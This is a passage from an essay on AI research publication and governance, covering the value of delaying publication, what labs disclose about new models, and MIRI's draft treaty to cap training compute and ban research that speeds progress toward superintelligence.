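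The formula for early publication gives a rough estimate of what such a wait achieves. If a method would make everyone's research 5 percent faster and nobody else finds it in the meantime, waiting six months to publish it delays later milestones by about nine days. A six-month head start on a useful method may be worth a great deal to Google. Nine days per paper is a small gain for someone who wants more time for safety research, though it would add up over many papers. Even if a few American companies keep their methods secret, everyone else can still publish, as DeepSeek did with R1.

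When companies release a major model, they usually describe its abilities, the dangers they tested for and some of its failures. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures but lets them remove trade secrets. Someone worried about information that speeds up research would recommend roughly this division between what to publish and what to withhold, because readers can learn how a model misbehaves without learning how to train one. But outsiders who don't know how a company trained a model have more trouble working out why it misbehaves.

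### Restricting research by treaty

MIRI, which stopped publishing most of its own results in 2018, has since proposed restricting everyone's AI research. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it should be illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, and would track AI chips to check compliance. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

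The ban on research follows from the limit on computation. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, then after three years a developer who stays within a fixed limit could build a system that would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the improvement in methods.

A treaty could also help when two competing labs would both be better off without a new method but neither can risk forgoing it alone. Unlike voluntary secrecy, a treaty that bound both labs, and that both trusted, could let them both forgo it.

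Trust would be harder to establish for research than for chips. Inspectors can find a large data center by its power supply and purchases, but a training method may fit in one sentence, and a researcher can think of it at home. Officials would also have to decide which research to ban, and a technique that makes a translation app cheaper to run may also make a more dangerous system cheaper to train. The draft relies on legal penalties and several kinds of monitoring, which again raises Bostrom's worry about an oppressive enforcement apparatus. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.
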